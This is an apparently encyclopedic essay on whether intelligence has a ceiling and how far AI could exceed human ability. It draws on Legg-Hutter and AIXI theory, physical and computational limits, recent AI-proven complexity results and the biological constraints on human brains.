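# Whether intelligence has a ceiling, and how far AI could exceed human ability

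## What it would mean for intelligence to have a ceiling

Most people who write about artificial intelligence (AI) use "intelligence" to mean the ability to do well at many different tasks, such as proving theorems, diagnosing illnesses and running a company. Intelligence has a ceiling if there is a level of performance that no system can exceed, either at all or at a price anyone could pay. Nobody knows where that level is. People might already be close to it, in which case machines could catch up with the best experts and then improve only a little more. Or it may be far above the best experts, and machines may be able to go well beyond them.

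If progress stops near the human level, AI amounts to cheap labour on an unprecedented scale. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, conservatively estimates that better chips and algorithms cut the computing cost of a fixed piece of AI work at least fourfold every year. If that continues, work that takes $1 billion of computing today will cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. A small firm could then afford the kind of run OpenAI used to construct a proof that the equations of fluid flow, under an outside force, can break down in finite time. The report calls this prospect "Cognitive Industrialization", and it does not require the best AI systems to get any better than they are now.

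If progress does not stop there, people may have to deal with systems whose work they cannot follow, such as designs that function for reasons no engineer can explain or plans whose purpose no official can judge. Checking the work of a system far more capable than any available checker is a different problem from checking a competent worker, and Genewein and colleagues consider it unsolved.

Defining intelligence by performance leaves aside consciousness and how a system gets its results. The Legg-Hutter score, a theoretical measure that averages an agent's reward over all computable environments, formalises this definition. Under a performance definition, the ceiling may differ from task to task. Headroom is the gap between the best human performance on a task and the ceiling for that task. Noughts and crosses has no headroom, because any careful adult can play it without ever losing. A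 system is superhuman at a task if it does better than the best human, whatever its other abilities, so a pocket calculator is superhuman at long division.

### Four kinds of ceiling

Some tasks have a best possible result, and anyone who reaches it cannot improve further. Checkers, which researchers solved in 2007, is the standard example. *The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy, 2017) uses it to argue that intelligence is only apparent in solving problems, and that some problems eventually leave no room for improvement.

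Physics and mathematics set another kind of limit. No signal can travel faster than light, erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy, and no program can determine, for every other program, whether it will ever stop. These limits certainly exist but, as Genewein and colleagues admit, they rarely settle a concrete question. For example, we can't use them to work out whether a machine could cure ageing.

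Limited resources can stop progress long before physics does. Perfect chess would require searching a game tree too large for any computer, so no machine will play provably perfect chess, although programs with good rules of thumb play superbly using little computing power. This kind of ceiling rises as computing gets cheaper, but slowly if each step takes ten times the resources of the last. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who popularised the idea of a coming "singularity" in machine intelligence, described AI progress in roughly these terms to the technology writer Kevin Kelly, saying that exponential improvement in computing and algorithms adds one level at a time. Kelly (2017) took this as a concession that effort was growing exponentially but results were not.

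There may also be a point beyond which extra ability helps little. Kelly calls overlooking this "thinkism", the belief that only a shortage of thinking holds progress back. Kelly argues that reading and reflection alone will not reveal how cells age, because somebody has to run the experiments, and a cell's metabolism takes time. A better scientist may need fewer experiments but still has to wait for each one.

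These four are easy to confuse. An engineer could show that physics permits far better minds than ours without showing that anyone could afford to build one. The fact that a drug trial takes years, however clever its designer, is evidence about the marginal returns to intelligence (how much more a system achieves when its intelligence rises and everything else stays fixed), not about whether the designer could be cleverer.

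### Faster, more numerous or better

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways a system could outdo people. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform any existing organisation. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and thinks better, as humans think better than chimpanzees.

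Researchers disagree about how much speed alone would add to intelligence. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh adapts a remark by the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge to argue that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. Walsh adds that intelligence depends on years of experience and training as well as on clock speed. Yampolskiy replies that an Intel 286, a processor from the 1980s, is too slow for live speech recognition, but the same chip could manage it if sped up enough. Most IQ tests are also timed, so a faster mind would score higher on them. A dog seems to lack something that chess requires, and thinking faster would not supply it, but a mathematician would usually benefit more from having a hundred years to work on a problem instead of one. Walsh's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that speed can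 raise a system to the human level, but a weaker reason to doubt what it could do for a system already there.

The number of systems matters for a similar reason. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, suggest that general machine intelligence may arrive as societies of agents with joint capacities beyond those of any one model. Operators can copy a digital worker along with everything it has learned, and run as many copies as their computers allow. Genewein and colleagues ask the reader to imagine millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today, and find it hard to argue that this would still count as human-level AI. They leave open which problems such a group could solve. Some problems can be divided among many workers, but others need a single mind to work through the steps in order. Still, a limit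 on the quality of single minds would not by itself keep AI as a whole at the human level.

### What AGI and ASI mean

Genewein and colleagues use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean a system about as capable as the median person on most cognitive tasks. Current models already exceed people in many respects and fall short in others, a profile researchers call jagged, so the first AGI would already be superhuman at many things.

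Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a system that outperforms large groups of human experts across virtually all cognitive tasks. Under the DeepMind report's deliberately high standard, an ASI must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and it must do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. The report limits the experts to 2010 technology because with unlimited tools they could in principle build an ASI and have it solve the problem. AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, does not qualify because it excels in only one domain. A system that matched experts in every domain without outperforming them in any would fall somewhere between AGI and ASI.

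The test compares a system with an organisation about the size of a research field, so the system can pass through speed, numbers or quality. But nobody could run the test, because it would occupy as many specialists as a small city has people for a decade. Genewein and colleagues concede that people might not readily recognise an ASI if they had one, especially if they gave it only mundane work.

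### Why "twice as intelligent" has no fixed meaning

Headcounts and years may seem a clumsy measure, but IQ is a worse one because it only ranks people. Test makers set the average score at 100 and spread the scores so that about two-thirds of people fall between 85 and 115. Someone who scores 130 has done better than roughly 98 percent of the population. No score represents zero intelligence, so someone with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 70, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C.

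IQ scores rank people against each other, so the scale also stops being meaningful at scores too rare for anyone to have. On the usual assumptions, about one person in 76 billion would score 200, and the world has only some eight billion people. Saying that a machine has an IQ of 1,000 can therefore only be figurative.

Claims about the growth of intelligence have the same problem. Walsh points out that a quantity that grows exponentially on one scale grows in equal steps on the logarithm of that scale, so whether intelligence is "exploding" depends on a choice of units that nobody has justified. Sceptics' claims have this problem too. Kelly complains that AIs are not getting twice as smart every three years, or even every ten, but he also holds that no metric for smartness exists. Researchers can measure narrower things, such as games won against a given opponent, the error in a forecast,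 or the hours of expert work that a system replaces. "Twice" has a meaning on each of these measures, but the meaning differs between them.

### The case in three claims

The case for greatly superhuman AI rests on three claims.

1. Human ability is not near the ceiling on the tasks that matter.
2. Machines can pass the human level on those tasks.
3. Passing it makes a large practical difference.

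Any one of these claims can be false while the others are true. In chess, machines surpassed the world champion long ago, so the first two were true of that game, but life outside chess changed little. There could also be tasks where performance well above the human level is possible, but machines never reach it because they learn from human examples.

In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good made the classic argument for an "intelligence explosion". He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of the cleverest person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better ones, which would lead to the explosion and make the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make". Good's definition already assumes that the machine surpasses people and can design better machines. His argument describes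 what would follow if such a machine existed, but gives no reason to think that one is possible.

In 1993, Vinge predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years and that the human era would end soon after. That period ended in 2023 without an ASI. Vinge later suggested answering "Yes, but only briefly" to the question of whether computers would ever be as smart as humans. Bostrom likewise wrote in 2002 that machines and people would probably be roughly matched for only a short time, and his 2014 book brought the argument to a wide readership. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) describes the study of what lies beyond AGI as moving from philosophical speculation to empirical research and questions of governance.

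*Plenty of Room Above Us*, a chapter of Luke Muehlhauser's e-book *Facing the Intelligence Explosion* (2013), gives a reason for the first claim. It describes the human level of intelligence as an accident of evolution, the product of constraints such as slow neurons and the size of skull that fits through a birth canal. It adds that the gap between Einstein and a village idiot is tiny compared with the gap between the village idiot and a mouse. The point about skulls is a real argument, because birth canals don't limit the size of a computer. The comparison with the mouse is less secure, because it assumes that intelligence can be measured on a single scale.

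Good's explosion is an extra claim about pace, and a person can reject it and keep the other three. Walsh came close to this in 2016, expecting superhuman machines within 30 or 40 years and arguing only that their intelligence would not run away exponentially.

### Doubts about the scale and about the limit

Kelly denies that intelligence can be measured on a single scale, and suggests that no evidence would establish how to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. Squirrels remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person can do. On this view, minds consist of many abilities, and the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless.

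The first half of this may well be right, but the conclusion does not follow. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a blog post from Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP), gives a counterexample from baseball. Playing centre field takes running, throwing, hitting and several other skills, and every major-league centre fielder is better than the post's author at all of them. One player can therefore be better than another even without a single scale of baseball ability. Kelly also argues that every design involves trade-offs, so a mind that does everything will lose to specialists. That holds for designs with the same resources, but a generalist machine with a thousand times the resources of a brain could lose to specialised machines at every task and still beat every human. A collection of specialised machines would also weaken Kelly's case. Kelly is right that no single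 machine outdoes an average person at every physical task, but the industrial revolution happened without one.

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC puzzles to test how well systems generalise, made a related objection in a 2017 essay against the intelligence explosion. He argued that intelligence is always fitted to a situation. A brain works inside a body, an environment and a culture, and much of what it achieves comes from them, so there is no general quantity inside the head to increase. This is a strong objection to the idea that an isolated machine could master the world by thinking alone, but it applies less to systems that learn from a large share of what people have written and use human tools.

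Kelly also argues that intelligence is presumably finite, because every physical quantity we know is, and asks what evidence there is that people are not already at the maximum. But a finite maximum can still be very high, and Kelly's own examples, the calculator and the search engine that holds six billion pages, already exceed people at particular tasks. The question therefore needs a separate answer for each kind of task.

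Walsh suggests more cautiously that intelligence may have a limit that nobody designed, as some complex systems do. Human social groups, for example, are capped at between 100 and 250 stable relationships. Walsh sees no reason to place the limit on intelligence at or near the human level and little reason to place it far above. Yampolskiy grants that limits exist but thinks they may be too distant to matter in practice. Neither has evidence for where the limit is. Still, if it could be anywhere above the human level, it would be a coincidence for it to be just above, unless something specific ties machines to that level. Genewein and colleagues think a plateau at or near human intelligence is unlikely, at least for groups of AI systems.

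Walsh and Yampolskiy disagree about diminishing returns. Walsh notes that if each improvement to a system is half the size of the last, the system can improve forever but never more than double its starting intelligence, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on approaches 2. Yampolskiy counters with the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, whose steps also shrink but whose sum grows without limit. Both sums are correct, and which one AI resembles is an empirical question. But Yampolskiy's series needs 12,367 terms to pass 10 and more than 272 million to pass 20, so if every term were a research project, funding would run out long before the sum reached 20.

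## Limits set by physics, computability and complexity

Any physical mind, whether a brain or a data centre, can do only so much computing per second, and computing can solve only some problems. It is harder to work out how far these limits are above human performance. The physical limits leave enormous room for improvement, but for some well-studied problems in computer science there is almost none left.

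### How much computing physics allows

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvin. Erasure sets the bit to 0 whatever it was before, so two possible states become one, and the surroundings have to absorb the lost disorder as heat. At body temperature (310 kelvin) the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

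A human brain runs on roughly 20 watts, enough to erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second at the thermodynamic minimum energy per bit. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, cites estimates that the brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations a second. The ratio suggests that the brain uses about a million times more energy than it must.

That comparison overstates the brain's distance from the bound, because a single operation can involve many bit erasures. An ordinary circuit that multiplies two numbers creates and discards many intermediate bits, and erasing each one uses energy. If each brain operation involved a thousand erasures, the brain would be within a factor of 700 to 7,000 of the bound. But the bound sets no minimum energy for a computation that erases nothing. Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed in 1973 that any computation can run reversibly, without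 erasing bits, if it uses extra steps and memory. Landauer's bound therefore limits only machines that erase bits. These include every commercial chip, and even those chips are far from the bound. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip launched in 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second on 700 watts. Each operation uses some 240 million times the minimum energy for erasing one bit at room temperature.

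Physics also limits how fast a system can process information. Hans Bremermann, a mathematician and biophysicist, argued in 1962 that a system of mass m can process at most mc²/h bits a second, where c is the speed of light and h is Planck's constant. In quantum mechanics, a system's energy limits how fast it can change, and mc² is all the energy the mass contains. For one kilogram, the limit is about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second.

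The physicist Jacob Bekenstein found a similar bound on memory in 1981 while studying black holes. A sphere of radius R that contains energy E can hold at most 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits, where ħ is h divided by 2π. For a sphere with the mass and volume of a human brain, the limit is about 2.6 × 10⁴² bits.

Larger machines have longer delays between their parts, because a signal needs at least d/c seconds to travel a distance d, where c is the speed of light. Light takes about 42 milliseconds to cover the diameter of the Earth, and a chip running at three billion cycles a second completes more than 100 million cycles in that time. The parts of a planet-sized machine would therefore have to work mostly on their own.

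In 2000 Seth Lloyd, a physicist at MIT, combined several of these bounds in a design for an "ultimate laptop" that weighs one kilogram and fills one litre. It could perform 4mc²/h operations a second, or about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰, on roughly 10³¹ bits. It would have to turn its whole mass into energy, and its inside would resemble a thermonuclear explosion. Nobody will build one, but it would be faster than the H100 by a factor of about 5 × 10³⁵, so even a computer thirty orders of magnitude slower than the laptop would be about 500,000 times faster than an H100. Hutter similarly argues that today's machines are so far from the physical limits that turning the planet into "computronium", the best possible computer per unit of matter, would transform the world, even though its speed would still be finite.

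These physical bounds apply to computing power, but the case for superhuman AI depends on better performance. Genewein and colleagues point out that adding computing power to brute-force search fails in nearly every non-toy domain, including chess. Progress has come from searching more cleverly. The bounds therefore remove one possible reason for a ceiling near the human level, but they cannot show that performance keeps rising with computing power.

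### The highest possible score

A theory of the ceiling also needs a measure of performance. In 2007 Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter proposed the one that now carries their names:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is an agent, and the sum runs over every computable environment μ. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment, so simple environments count for more. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program about one in a million. The weights add to no more than 1, so every agent scores between 0 and 1.

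AIXI, which Hutter had devised earlier, is the agent with the highest possible score. Before each action, it considers every program that could have produced its experience so far. It weights these programs by length, halving the weight for each extra bit. For every possible strategy, it then takes the weighted average of the rewards that the programs predict up to some horizon, and it carries out the first step of the strategy with the highest average.

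Suppose AIXI faces two buttons, and the left one has given a reward on every other press. A short program, "left gives a reward on odd presses", fits this record. So does a longer one, "left gives a reward on odd presses until the tenth, then never again". AIXI gives most weight to the short program. It has not tried the right button, and some of the other programs that fit the record predict that the right button gives far more reward. If many presses are left, trying it once increases the total reward AIXI can expect. AIXI therefore explores without a separate rule for curiosity, and it stops once it has little left to gain by learning.

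No agent can have a higher Legg-Hutter score than AIXI, because AIXI maximises exactly the average that the score measures. Other agents can beat it in particular environments, as a program with built-in knowledge of chess would beat an AIXI that had never seen the game. Genewein and colleagues add that AIXI is a learning method, so the fair comparison is with another learning method given the same data. A specialised method may still win on a narrow set of tasks, but AIXI eventually overtakes it as the set broadens.

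Nobody can build AIXI, because to find out which programs fit its experience, it would have to determine whether each of them will ever produce another output, and no program can do that in every case. In 2011 Joel Veness and colleagues built an approximation that considers a limited class of models and samples possible futures instead of examining them all. It learned simple games, including a small version of poker and a version of Pac-Man in which the player sees only part of the maze. But Genewein and colleagues warn that brute-force approximations need very rapidly growing amounts of computing power for each equal gain in score.

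The score also depends on an arbitrary choice of programming language, because the length of a program varies with the language. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that in a badly chosen language, the shortest programs might describe worlds that forever punish any departure from some fixed routine. AIXI would then follow the routine and never discover that no punishment would follow if it stopped. They also showed that with a suitable language, any computable agent can score close to the maximum. So AIXI shows that a general measure of intelligence can have a maximum, but the theory gives no usable figure for how far below it people are.

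### Hutter on bounds and speed

Hutter (2012) considers whether a top score would rule out an intelligence explosion. In a world that consisted only of noughts and crosses it would, because faster computers could not improve on perfect play. In a world that consisted only of chess, a best strategy would also exist but be out of practical reach, so players could keep getting closer to the top score without ever reaching it. Hutter thinks the universe might contain enough matter to build a perfect chess player, but probably not a perfect Go player.

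Whether that counts as an explosion depends partly on the scale, as Walsh noted. If I is a score between 0 and 1, then 1/(1 − I) turns 0.9 into 10, 0.99 into 100 and 0.999 into 1,000, and goes to infinity as I approaches 1. Hutter finds the original scale more natural, since a gain of 0.001 looks small on it. Yet even on a bounded scale, a small gain might be decisive among agents that are all close to the top, much as a split second can decide a race.

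Hutter also considers whether people are already near the top. Behaviour that once seemed irrational has often turned out to make sense given the person's actual goals, so perhaps humans achieve their goals almost as well as anything could. Hutter doubts this but cannot rule it out and, like Walsh, sees no good argument for placing humans near the top, even of the biological range.

The essay separates speed from intelligence with a thought experiment. If an agent and its surroundings both run twice as fast, nothing changes from the agent's point of view. If only the agent speeds up, it can think longer about each observation, but it receives less new information per hour of thought. If only the surroundings speed up, the agent gets more information but has less time to think about it. The gains from extra thought or extra information probably run out, because each is of limited use without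 the other.

Hutter argues that if humans were close to the upper bound on intelligence, minds beyond it could differ from ours only in speed and in the information available to them. People could then follow such minds by recording what they did and playing it back in slow motion. If humans are far below the bound, slowing the recording down would not be enough to follow them.

### What no program can decide

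Some problems have no general method of solution, however fast the computer. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no general method can determine whether any given program will ever stop. Five years earlier Kurt Gödel had shown that any consistent set of axioms that a program can list, and that is rich enough for arithmetic, leaves some arithmetical statements neither provable nor refutable.

These theorems rule out any single method that works for every case, but individual cases may still be solvable. In 2024, for instance, an online group of mostly amateur researchers finished proving which Turing machines with five states and two symbols stop when started on a blank tape. They also proved that the longest-running of these takes 47,176,870 steps. Deciding whether one six-state machine stops is so similar to unsolved problems in number theory that nobody has known how to approach it. A more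 capable mathematician could settle more of these cases.

The physicist Roger Penrose has argued that people escape such limits, because a human mathematician can see that Gödel's unprovable statement is true. If he were right, humans would have an ability that no computer could match. But the statement is true only if the axioms are consistent, and people have no infallible way of knowing whether a complicated system is consistent, least of all their own reasoning. Most researchers therefore assume that the limits apply to brains too and give people no advantage over machines.

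The "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready popularized in the 1990s, show that all methods of search or prediction, including random guessing, do equally well when averaged over all possible problems with equal weight. This seems to rule out general intelligence. Suppose someone has seen seven binary digits, all zeros, and must guess the eighth. Exactly one eight-digit sequence continues with a 0 and one with a 1, so if all sequences are equally likely, the seven zeros don't help.

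Chollet's 2017 essay bases its case against general intelligence partly on the no-free-lunch theorems. The theorems are correct, but they average performance over all possible worlds, giving patternless worlds as much weight as orderly ones. In a world with stable laws, a method that expects patterns will beat guessing across a huge range of tasks. The Legg-Hutter score gives more weight to simple environments for this reason, which allows one agent to outscore another. The theorems do show that every successful learner depends on assumptions about its world, and would do badly in a world where those assumptions were false.

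### Problems that outgrow any computer

Many problems are solvable in principle but take too long to solve. Complexity theorists call a method efficient if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The class NP contains the problems for which anyone can check a proposed solution efficiently. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient method for it would give an efficient method for everything in NP. Almost all experts believe that no such method exists (P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it.

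Suppose the best method for a problem with n parts takes 2ⁿ steps. Doubling a computer's speed adds one to the largest n it can handle, and making it a million times faster adds only 20. If each step is one operation, an H100 could solve the problem for 74 parts in a year. Lloyd's ultimate laptop, running at the limit of physics, could solve it for 193, only 119 more, despite being almost 36 orders of magnitude faster. An AI that attacked such a problem by brute force would gain hardly anything from better hardware, and a cleverer AI could not find a faster method if none exists.

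But people who face NP-hard problems rarely need a method that is perfect in every case. The travelling salesman problem, a well-known example, asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. In 2006 a team led by the mathematician William Cook solved an instance with 85,900 points, taken from chip design, and proved that no shorter tour exists. Their program exploits structure that the worst cases lack. For ordinary distances, a fast method from 1976 always finds a tour at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest. Researchers did not improve this guarantee until 2020, and then only by 10⁻³⁶, according to the computer scientist Bill Gasarch's post *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity.

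NP-hardness therefore prevents any intelligence from solving all such problems perfectly, so an ASI could not simply compute the best schedule for every factory. There is also less headroom than the word "hard" suggests. If a delivery firm's routes are already within one percent of the shortest possible, a perfect planner could shorten them by one percent at most.

### Limits that moved in 2026

In October 2026 OpenAI proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which makes some of these limits much firmer. The computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed it in 2002. It concerns a network in which each point needs a colour, and each link has a rule that matches every colour at one end with exactly one colour at the other. If all the rules can hold at once, finding the colours is easy, because choosing a colour for one point determines the colours of every point connected to it. Khot conjectured that the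 problem becomes intractable when even a small share of the rules must fail. With enough colours, it is NP-hard to tell a network in which 99 percent of the rules can hold at once from one in which at most 1 percent can. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes the conjecture more loosely as the claim that satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard, even if a poor approximation is acceptable.

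The consequences extend to problems other than colouring, such as Max Cut, which asks how to split a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A method from 1995 guarantees at least 87.8 percent of the best possible number. Earlier proofs had shown only that guaranteeing more than about 94.1 percent is NP-hard, so a better algorithm might have existed between the two figures. The conjecture implies that none exists, unless P = NP. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reports that OpenAI's work also includes direct proofs for Max Cut and for constraint problems in general, which don't rely on the conjecture. Human researchers had therefore reached the ceiling for Max Cut in 1995, and no AI will raise the guarantee, though one might still do better on the particular networks that people care about.

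The same release moved another limit in the opposite direction. The Fourier transform breaks a signal into its frequencies, and MRI scanners and mobile phones use it constantly. Since 1965 the standard method, the fast Fourier transform, has needed about n log n operations for n samples. OpenAI beat that by a tiny amount in October and by much more in November. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) explains that the necessary number is about n times the square root of log n. The proof gives a faster method and shows that no method can be substantially faster still. It applies to a standard model in which each operation multiplies two earlier values by constants and adds the results.

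For a million samples, log n is about 20 and its square root is about 4.5. Maier concludes that even a perfect implementation could save a factor of four or five at most, and real programs spend much of their time moving data, which the model ignores. The 1965 improvement was far larger. Computing the transform directly takes about n² operations, so for a million samples the fast method needed about 50,000 times fewer operations. That method had been within a factor of five of the ceiling for sixty years, though researchers were wrong to suspect that it was optimal.

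Multiplication of whole numbers is a more extreme case. In 2019, David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven found a method that multiplies two n-bit numbers in about n log n steps. Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, writes that experts widely believed this was the best possible. OpenAI's method replaces log n with (log n)^(1 − κ). In the original paper κ was 2⁻¹⁸², and according to Gasarch's post, outside contributors checked the algorithm by computer and raised κ to about 2⁻¹⁴·⁴. Even with that value, the saving by this formula is less than 0.02 percent for numbers a trillion bits long, before counting overheads. Harvey still calls the advance enormous, because any fixed power of log n eventually exceeds the improvements that earlier researchers worked hard to achieve.

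Theorists were also wrong about matrix multiplication, which takes up most of the computing in modern AI. Many expected that two n × n matrices could be multiplied in almost n² steps. The best known exponent was 2.3712 by August 2026, and OpenAI lowered it to 2.25 in October. In November, OpenAI proved that no method can do better. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, had expected this kind of result to be nearly as difficult as proving P ≠ NP.

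The Exponential Time Hypothesis also turned out to be false. It concerns 3-SAT, in which each of many clauses names three yes-or-no variables or their opposites, and the task is to make every clause true. The hypothesis says that any method for solving 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for n variables, for some fixed c greater than zero. Many proofs that other problems are hard depended on it. OpenAI refuted it in late October with a computer-checked proof, and Anthropic followed with its own paper. The new method takes roughly 2^(n log log n/√(log n)) steps, so the exponent grows more slowly than n.

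This has not made hard problems practical to solve. Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the method gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating it into 3-SAT adds too many variables. The same applies to Subset Sum, which asks whether some of a list of numbers add up to a given total. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the October results, lists an algorithm for it that takes about 2^(0.49n) steps, where the usual one takes 2^(0.5n). With 100 numbers, that halves the work. Even for 3-SAT, Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than the roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms in the observable universe.

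Computer scientists call such algorithms "galactic", because they beat existing methods only on inputs too large to occur in practice. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, notes in *What AI math is like* (2026) that most, though not all, of the recent AI-discovered algorithms seem to be galactic. Specialists misjudged the limits for multiplication, matrices and 3-SAT within a few months of each other, so expert opinion about where a limit lies is weak evidence. Yet the best human methods for these old, heavily studied problems left little room for practical improvement. The same may not be true of tasks such as drug design, where nobody has a comparable theory of the optimum.

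### The claim that human-like AI is intractable

In 2024 the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues published *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, which argues that complexity theory rules out building human-like AI through machine learning. They imagine an engineer with every advantage, including error-free examples of human behaviour and any learning method, known or unknown. The engineer must find a program of limited size that responds to situations as a person might, but the program only has to do this slightly better than chance.

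The proof starts from a problem that complexity theorists already know to be hard: given samples of situations and responses, decide whether some short program reproduces them perfectly or no short program beats chance. A procedure that could always learn human-like behaviour efficiently would also solve this problem efficiently. If it found a program that beat chance, then some short program must reproduce the samples perfectly, and if it found none, then no short program beats chance. This would contradict a standard assumption close to P ≠ NP. Even a very poor approximation is hard to find, so the usual reply to a hardness proof, that approximations are good enough, fails here.

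Michael Guerzhoy, who teaches machine learning at the University of Toronto, replied later that year that the proof rests on an unjustified assumption about the data. The proof shows that no efficient method works for every possible pattern of situations and responses, but an engineer needs a method only for the pattern that people produce. Human behaviour is highly structured, and nothing in the proof shows that it resembles the hard cases. Guerzhoy sees two obstacles to repairing the proof: it would need a precise definition of "human-like", and it would have to account for the built-in biases that make some patterns much easier than others for actual systems to learn.

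Guerzhoy's objection succeeds. The proof uses no facts about people, so the same reasoning would apply to recognising handwritten digits, which machines learned to do decades ago. Even a repaired proof would not undermine most of the case for superhuman AI, because a system can outperform people without behaving like them. For example, AlphaGo did not need to imitate human players' mistakes to beat them.

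### Deutsch's universal explainers

David Deutsch, one of the founders of quantum computing, argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that humans can understand anything that any other being or machine can. Any general-purpose computer can run any program, given enough time and memory, and so can a person with pencil and paper. Deutsch adds that the ability to create and understand explanations has no degrees beyond a certain threshold, and that humans, whom he calls "universal explainers", have passed it. A machine could still be faster than a person or have more memory, but people can gain speed and memory by using computers. On this view, a quality superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, one that thinks better and not just faster, is impossible.

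It is doubtful that running a program is enough for understanding. Someone who carried out AlphaGo's calculations by hand would play brilliant moves without knowing why they were good. The argument therefore needs Deutsch's separate claim about explanation, which is a conjecture about minds, not a theorem of computer science. Even that claim implies little about performance within a fixed time. A home computer from 1985 is also universal in Turing's sense, but a modern chess program on a modern machine would easily beat it.

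The 2026 proofs offer a rough test, because they put people in the position Hutter described, studying the recorded output of something faster. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, told Aaronson that the paper was impossible to read without AI help and that its central construction was "alien craziness". Harvey spent two weeks on the multiplication paper and understood only a small fraction of it, while Claude Fable 5.1 appeared to take in the whole argument within minutes. But Harvey did make progress by asking the model many questions. And the computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali each posted a simpler proof within days of the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, according to Computational Complexity.

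So far this fits Deutsch's view fairly well, since experts seem able to follow the machines if they get enough time and help. But they may not have enough time. At one operation a second, a person would need about 32 million years to work through what an H100 does in one second. Most of that work is repetitive, and a good explanation can compress it enormously, as O'Donnell's and Kintali's proofs did. If some important result has no short explanation, people won't be able to follow it in practice, even if Deutsch is right that they could in principle.

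## What constrains the human brain, and which constraints machines share

The laws of physics allow far more computing than a human brain performs. The brain is limited because it is made of living cells, which need food, have to fit inside a skull and send signals through thin fibres that sometimes misfire. Computers don't have these constraints, though they have others. If biology accounts for most of the limits on human thought, human ability is a poor guide to where the ceiling on intelligence is.

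### Food and birth

The brain's 20 watts is less than a typical laptop charger supplies, but it is a lot of power for an animal's body to provide. According to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, the brain makes up 2 percent of a person's weight and uses 20 percent of the body's energy at rest. In newborns it uses 65 percent.

The brain's energy supply limits how often its neurons can fire. A neuron signals by letting charged atoms rush through its membrane, which produces a brief electrical pulse called a spike. It then uses energy to pump the atoms back. Some neurons can fire hundreds of times a second, but those in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, average only a few. In 2003 the neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated that the brain has enough energy to keep perhaps 1 percent of its cortical neurons highly active at once. Landauer's limit is not what restricts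 firing, because by the figures in *Necessary conditions for a self-reading loop* (2026), a brain would reach that limit only if each of its 86 billion neurons erased 78 billion bits a second.

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel argues that food long capped the number of neurons our ancestors could support. Great apes have 20 to 40 billion neurons and must spend up to eight hours a day foraging. In her view, human ancestors could support more because they learned to cook, and cooked food yields more calories. Scientific American dates the change to about 1.5 million years ago, although archaeologists have little firm evidence of controlled fire from that early.

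Birth also limits brain size. A newborn's head barely fits through its mother's pelvis, and the usual explanation is that walking upright favours a narrow pelvis. Human babies are therefore born with brains less than a third of adult size. In 2012 the anthropologist Holly Dunsworth and colleagues proposed that the mother's metabolism, not her pelvis, determines when a baby is born, because a fetus eventually needs more energy than she can supply. On either account, the limit comes from the mother's body, so it isn't evidence about how much a larger brain could do.

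### Why bigger or denser brains gain little

Even if food and childbirth did not limit brain size, a larger brain would have a wiring problem. If every neuron connected to every other, doubling the number of neurons would roughly quadruple the number of connections. Real neurons connect to only a few thousand others, most of them nearby. Long fibres called axons link distant regions and form the brain's white matter. *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity* reports that white matter takes up about a third of the cerebrum in small primates and 48 percent in humans. Despite the extra wiring, larger brains are less well connected, and signals between regions take longer routes.

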